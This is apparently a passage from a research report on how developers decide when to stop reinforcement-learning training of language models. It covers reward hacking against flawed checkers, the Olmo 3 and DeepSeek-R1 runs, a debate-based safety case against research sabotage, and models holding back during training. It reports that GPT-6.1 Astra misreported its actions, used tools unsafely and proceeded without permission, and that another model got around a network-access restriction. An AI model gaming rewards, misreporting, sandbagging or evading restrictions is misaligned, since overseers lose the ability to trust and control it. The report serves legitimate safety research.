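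A reward model's internal activity can also warn of reward hacking. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model whose internal representation of a response keeps mainly the information relevant to human preferences. They compared each new response with responses written before reinforcement learning, and flagged it if less than 1 percent of such earlier responses would be expected to be at least as unusual. A rising share of flagged responses is a signal to stop training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses stood out clearly from normal ones. However, the method measures how unusual a response is, so a much better kind of answer discovered by the policy might also be flagged.

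A more direct method is to use a measure of quality that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained medical models against a weak judge and a strong one. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. *EvalStop* (2026) automates this check by stopping runs whose outside scores diverge from their reward. In simulations, 98 percent of the runs it flagged were hacking the reward, but it has not yet been tested on real training data.

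If no suitable benchmark exists, a developer can pay experts to mark a sample of responses from each checkpoint. Finding the peak this way takes many marked responses. If two checkpoints are each correct about 74 percent of the time, estimating the difference between them with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 3,800 responses from each, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same questions. The experts also have to recognise wrong answers that training has made more persuasive.

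### Verifiable rewards

Automatic checks help with this problem, and in the debate study they led to the highest accuracy. They don't remove it entirely, because a checker can also make mistakes. A test suite may pass a program with a bug that no test covers, and the program then earns the same reward as a correct one.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable checker. The outcome depends on the share of correct responses the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. If this difference is positive, errors mostly slow learning down. If it is negative, more training makes the policy worse or leaves it stuck, and a KL penalty cannot fix this.

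The difference is an average, however, and a policy may learn to produce the errors that the checker misses. Suppose a policy gives correct answers 50 percent of the time, ordinary wrong answers 49 percent of the time and a special kind of wrong answer 1 percent of the time. The checker accepts 95 percent of the correct answers, none of the ordinary wrong ones and all of the special ones. It accepts only 2 percent of wrong answers overall, so the difference is a high 0.93. Yet the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the special wrong answer, because that earns 1.0, while always answering correctly earns 0.95. The pass-rate certificate correctly gives this policy a gap of zero under the checker's reward, since its pass rate is 100 percent, even though all of its answers are wrong.

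Experiments with planted errors support this concern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stall it or ruin the policy, and that neither the error rate nor the difference above predicted which would happen. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), hacking increased when the same wrong approach worked on many prompts. The hacking disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so the shared weights were spreading it. Two repairs removed the same number of checker errors, but the resulting true accuracies differed by up to 38 points. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy with 4 billion weights against seven flawed checkers and scored every response with an exact checker. It found that policies hacked the checkers that accepted too much.

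*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder problem with test suites that were weak but not deliberately sabotaged. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The problem may be milder because natural errors are scattered over particular tasks, so no single trick works everywhere.

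Where a general trick exists, developers may be able to predict when it will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding tasks with known loopholes and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit one. Repeated runs with the same training setup reached onset at different times, and a starting model that hacked more often did not always reach it sooner. They trained a simulator on ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the median onset for a larger model with an error of 11 percent. Estimating that median from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 24 percent. They also used the simulator to find an order of training problems that delayed hacking by 97 percent. But the method needs a detector for the loophole, so it cannot predict the onset of a trick that nobody has noticed.

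Audits can reveal some unknown ways of exploiting a proxy reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward from the checker rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. But an audit can still miss errors that its standard doesn't cover. The answer key in the debate study covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

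## How do developers decide to stop, and what depends on it?

Developers have to end each run without knowing how far the policy is from optimal. This does little harm for many products. It matters more for researchers who compare training methods, for safety arguments that assume training has converged, and for evaluators who want to know what a model could learn to do.

### What ended published runs

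*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a language model that had only learned to predict text. The reward came from automatic checks of each answer and its format. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The paper's description of the training settings gives no criterion for stopping at that point.

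Some of the improvement came from raising the limit on response length. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps could not have predicted this jump, because it would have described training with the shorter limit.

How finished the run looked also depended on which problems an engineer watched. Accuracy on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH soon reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent over the run.

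DeepSeek had a reason to stop the final stage of R1's training early. It had found that training longer with reward models trained on preferences could lead to reward hacking, so it used them in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. In one run with the reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems. A smaller optimality gap under that reward model would probably have meant a worse policy, as in other cases of overoptimisation.

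Computing power limited how long the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' data and code, trained Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute released the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about five days. The institute then continued the same run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the policy from step 2,300 as Olmo 3.1 Think. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extension cost about $226,000.

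| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 750 (Olmo 3) | Step 2,300 (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

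On AIME 2025, the score rose 1.8 points in the first 750 steps and 5.6 in the next 1,550, so it rose faster after the first release (0.36 points per 100 steps) than before it (0.24). An engineer looking only at this benchmark at step 750 might have concluded that more reinforcement learning would add little. The early gain was small enough to be noise, since each score comes from 32 responses to each of 30 problems and has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points.

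The network was the same throughout, so on IFBench the first release was about 20 points or more below the best the network can represent. But the chat score fell by 5 points during the extension, and the programming score barely changed. Whether the policy as a whole moved closer to optimal depends on how much weight each test gets.

Ettinger and colleagues stopped at step 2,300 because they ran out of computing resources, and they note that performance "had not yet fully saturated". The benchmarks therefore give a lower bound on the gap to optimal at step 750. They give no bound at step 2,300, though the gap was probably still above zero.

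The same team did use benchmark scores to decide how long to train in an earlier stage, when they trained the model with DPO. They tried different learning rates and amounts of data, picked the best candidates by score, and then read sample answers to judge them. Stopping early was important for good results. This procedure finds the best of the policies a team has tried, but it requires training all of them. Ettinger and colleagues say such searches are necessary because the theory of this kind of training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed.

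Instability can also end a run, as it did for the original setup in Khatri and colleagues' study. The first Olmo 3 run lost at least a day to instability but recovered.

### A release that depended on behaviour

Finishing a run and releasing the model are separate decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release that October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA. In tests of whether the model follows human intent, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported its actions and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

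Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before a task was done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain also said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

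None of these tests measures convergence. A policy can even fail them because it is close to optimal under its training reward. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 for every completed task, and in 5 percent of tasks the user would refuse permission for a necessary step. A policy that always goes ahead averages 1.0, while one that asks and accepts the refusal averages 0.95. The policy that always goes ahead therefore fails the behavioural test with an optimality gap of zero, while the one that asks passes despite a gap of 0.05. OpenAI could therefore decide against releasing Astra without knowing how close the model was to the optimum of any reward.

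Developers can also stop a training run for security reasons. In the same month, OpenAI stopped a run of a different model after the model got around a restriction on its network access, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### Comparisons at a single budget

Researchers often compare two training algorithms by giving both the same number of steps or GPU-hours. If one policy scores higher at the end, its algorithm may level off at a higher score with more training, or it may only approach the same score faster.

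Suppose algorithms X and Y both start from a pass rate of 0.30, and each halves its distance from its ceiling at regular intervals. Y has a ceiling of 0.60 and halves the distance every 1,000 steps. In the first case, X has the same ceiling but halves the distance every 500 steps. In the second, X takes 1,000 steps, like Y, but has a ceiling of 0.75.

| | X is faster | X has a higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
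| X after 1,000 steps | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Y after 1,000 steps | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| X after 5,000 steps | 0.600 | 0.736 |
| Y after 5,000 steps | 0.591 | 0.591 |

A paper that compared the algorithms after 1,000 steps would report a lead of 0.075 in both cases. By step 5,000 that lead has shrunk to 0.009 in the first case and grown to 0.145 in the second. Plotting the whole curve up to step 1,000 would help only a little, because the two versions of X never differ by more than about 0.02 before then. The faster algorithm may even have the lower ceiling, as with the two batch sizes that Khatri and colleagues compared.

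The Olmo team originally took about 15 days to train the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, which has 7 billion weights. The team later repeated the run with improved software and reached similar performance in 6 days. If they had compared the two systems after 6 days of training, the new one would have looked like a better way to train, although both led to about the same result.

Another of the team's comparisons is harder to interpret. They started reinforcement learning from two versions of the 7-billion-weight model, one that had only learned from example answers and one that had also gone through DPO. Before reinforcement learning, their average benchmark scores were 70.1 and 72.7. After 1,000 steps they were 71.9 and 74.1, so the difference shrank from 2.6 to 2.2 points. On AIME 2025 it shrank from 5.1 to 1.8, while on chat the DPO version kept its advantage. Each score comes from a single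 evaluation, so some of the changes may be noise.

The DPO version was the better choice for a budget of 1,000 steps, but it is less clear whether the other version would have caught up with more training. The larger Olmo model gained much of its improvement after step 750, so 1,000 steps may be too early to tell.

Budgets also affected the choice of training problems. Ettinger and colleagues could not test every combination of data and algorithm because reinforcement learning experiments were too slow and expensive. They judged individual datasets by trends over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, tested most changes to the algorithm on maths alone, and reused the smaller model's mix of problems for the larger model. This saved a lot of computation, but a dataset that helps only later in training could have looked useless in those early steps.

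The choice of measure also affects which policy looks better. A policy the team trained on problems from a single area earned a higher training reward in that area than one trained on the full mix, but the mixed policy did as well or better on outside benchmarks. Training only on precise instructions improved the model's score for following them but made it worse at chat. Comparing training rewards would have favoured the narrower runs.

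Researchers can distinguish how fast two algorithms learn from how well they finally perform by training both until their scores stop rising, though a later change to the training recipe may raise either score. If that takes too much computation, they can report scores at several training budgets and the computation each algorithm needed to reach the same score. They should also tune both algorithms equally. If a new algorithm gets the best of 20 learning rates and the older one gets a single default, the difference in scores may come from the tuning.

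If both runs train the same network, the weaker policy's optimality gap is still at least the difference in their scores, but that difference does not show what either algorithm would achieve with more training time.

### A safety case that assumes convergence

In a *safety case*, developers explain why they believe a system is safe for a particular use and support each step of the reasoning with evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

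Developers would train the agent through debate. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one player breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Simulated human judges decide the outcome. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both players.

The safety case then depends on four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so that neither player could gain much by switching to any other policy.
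- At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
- An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The claim about equilibrium requires a small optimality gap, since each player has to be close to the best possible response to the other. Suppose, as a simplification, that every dishonest answer earns at least 0.2 less than the best answer to the same question. Then at most 5 percent of a policy's answers can be dishonest if it is within 0.01 of optimal, and at most 50 percent if it is within 0.10. Without an upper bound on the gap, the calculation gives no limit on dishonest answers.

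Buhl and colleagues divide the equilibrium claim into three subclaims:

- **Existence.** Some pair of models with realistic computing power can play at an approximate global equilibrium. Developers would support this with a mathematical proof.
- **Local convergence.** Training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either player. The evidence would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable.
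- **Global convergence.** The local equilibrium that training found is also an approximate global one.

A developer can observe evidence of local convergence in any run, but that evidence can be misleading. The long plateau in the three-response problem would have passed both checks if a response worth 0.9 reads well. The reward curve is even harder to interpret in debate, as the experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed.

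To argue for global convergence, Buhl and colleagues first need to show that training could find the equilibrium in a realistic time. They point out that computers can efficiently solve a related class of games when the players' strategies fit in a table, but they call this weak evidence because the debate game does not fit in a table and ordinary training may take far longer. They also acknowledge that they have no good evidence against training getting stuck in a local optimum.

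A model might also hold back during training, so that good strategies never earn the reward that would reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could converge to the wrong equilibrium, though they call this mostly a hunch. To rule it out, their safety case requires *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not missing high rewards from untried strategies. Nobody knows how to obtain such guarantees, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap in their argument.

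In this report's terms, a complete exploration guarantee would be a certificate for the debate game. Several of the proposed methods would measure only part of what such a certificate requires. One is to draw many responses from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much more reward better exploration should find. Another is to continue training one player while the other's policy stays fixed, and check whether the fixed player's reward falls. A large fall would prove that the players were not at equilibrium, but a small one would prove little, which is the usual difficulty in measuring exploitability.

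Other proposals use information from inside the network. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new techniques of this kind will be necessary, which fits the earlier proof about hidden responses, since that proof does not cover tests that use the network's weights. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic about this research partly because the target is well defined. A developer would only have to determine whether the model is forgoing reward, not what counts as scheming. The result would be much less useful if the reward itself were wrong.

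Even if this problem were solved, the rest of the case would need more work, including evidence that the judges make few systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues conclude that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques".

Training in this plan does not stop when deployment begins. The developers would debate every action the agent takes and update its weights at regular intervals. The team restricts the plan to *low-stakes* settings, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. If ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between updates and T is the total number of decisions, the total loss compared with a well-aligned system is at most about

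ρk√T + ρε′T,

up to constant factors. Divided by T, the first term shrinks as the system makes more decisions, but the second stays at ρε′ per decision. With 100 decisions between updates and an error rate of 1 percent, the second term becomes the larger one after about 100 million decisions. The cost of stopping short of equilibrium therefore does not average out, although in a low-stakes setting it may be small enough to accept.

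Before anyone uses a research paper the agent has written, another copy of the model checks it, and the paper has to pass several independent rounds of debate. As with the agent, the developers would train this checker until it converged and they had exploration guarantees.

### Fine-tuning to measure dangerous capabilities

An evaluator may want to know what a model could do after further training, because someone with access to the weights could fine-tune it for a harmful purpose. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out. One way to find out is to fine-tune a copy under controlled conditions and measure its performance.

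The score after fine-tuning is a lower bound on what the network can do. If the score exceeds a danger threshold, the evaluator has shown that the network can be trained to have the dangerous capability. If it stays below the threshold, the network may lack the capability, or training may have stopped too soon.

The two Olmo releases show how large the difference can be. If IFBench had measured a dangerous ability and a safety policy had set the threshold at 60 percent, an evaluator who stopped at step 750 would have measured 47.6 percent and declared the model below it. After 1,550 more steps, the same network reached 68.1 percent. A 10-point safety margin would not have prevented the mistake, and choosing a sufficient margin in advance would have required an upper bound on the optimality gap.

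If a developer stops training a useful model too early, customers get a somewhat worse product, whereas an evaluator who stops a capability test too early makes the model look safer than it is.

*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, also warns that if models did hold back, a practical amount of training might fail to bring out everything they can do. The evaluator would then see a low score and a flat curve even though the network could do much better. The agenda lists detecting and measuring this behaviour among its open problems.

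Evaluators can make the task easier by estimating what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. If the attacker has 10,000 GPU-hours, the evaluator can train for 50,000 with an experienced team and several recipes. This is more informative about the risk than a short run, and it doesn't require finding the network's true optimum. The result still depends on the recipes, though. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped after a change to a single setting, and an attacker who found such a change could do better than the evaluator with less computation.

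### When tested behaviour is enough

Adequate behaviour arguably matters more than optimality, because users are affected by what a policy does, and developers can often measure that directly. If a model passes all 3,000 tests chosen at random from its intended tasks, its failure rate on such tasks is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds however far the policy is from optimal. Olmo 3 Think was a useful model at step 750, and its benchmark scores described its abilities accurately even though the same network could do better.

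For a writing assistant or a search tool, this is usually all a developer needs. The tests have to resemble real use, the people or programs marking them have to detect failures, the model has to behave the same way when nobody is testing it, and occasional mistakes have to be tolerable. Where these conditions hold, the optimality gap matters mainly for judging how much a better product might be worth pursuing.

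Testing is less reassuring when failures are rare and serious. An agent that takes a million actions a day with a failure rate of 0.1 percent fails 1,000 times a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a single failure. If one failure could be catastrophic, even that may not be enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not work in such high-stakes settings either, because it allows a small share of errors.

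Behavioural tests also fall short when nobody can mark them reliably. Debate training is meant to supervise models whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided. A reviewer who cannot tell a sound research result from a subtly false one cannot measure how often the agent is honest. The developer then has to rely on an argument about what training rewards, which depends on how close training came to the optimum. UK AISI points out that even if every optimal policy under a reward is safe, a policy that holds back may not be.

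The two approaches can support each other. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their argument with behavioural tests and evidence from inside the model, since several independent arguments may be convincing together even if each has flaws. Developers also have to repeat the tests whenever training resumes. During the extra training that produced Olmo 3.1, the model's safety score rose by almost 15 points and its chat score fell by 5, so the test results for the first release did not apply to the second.
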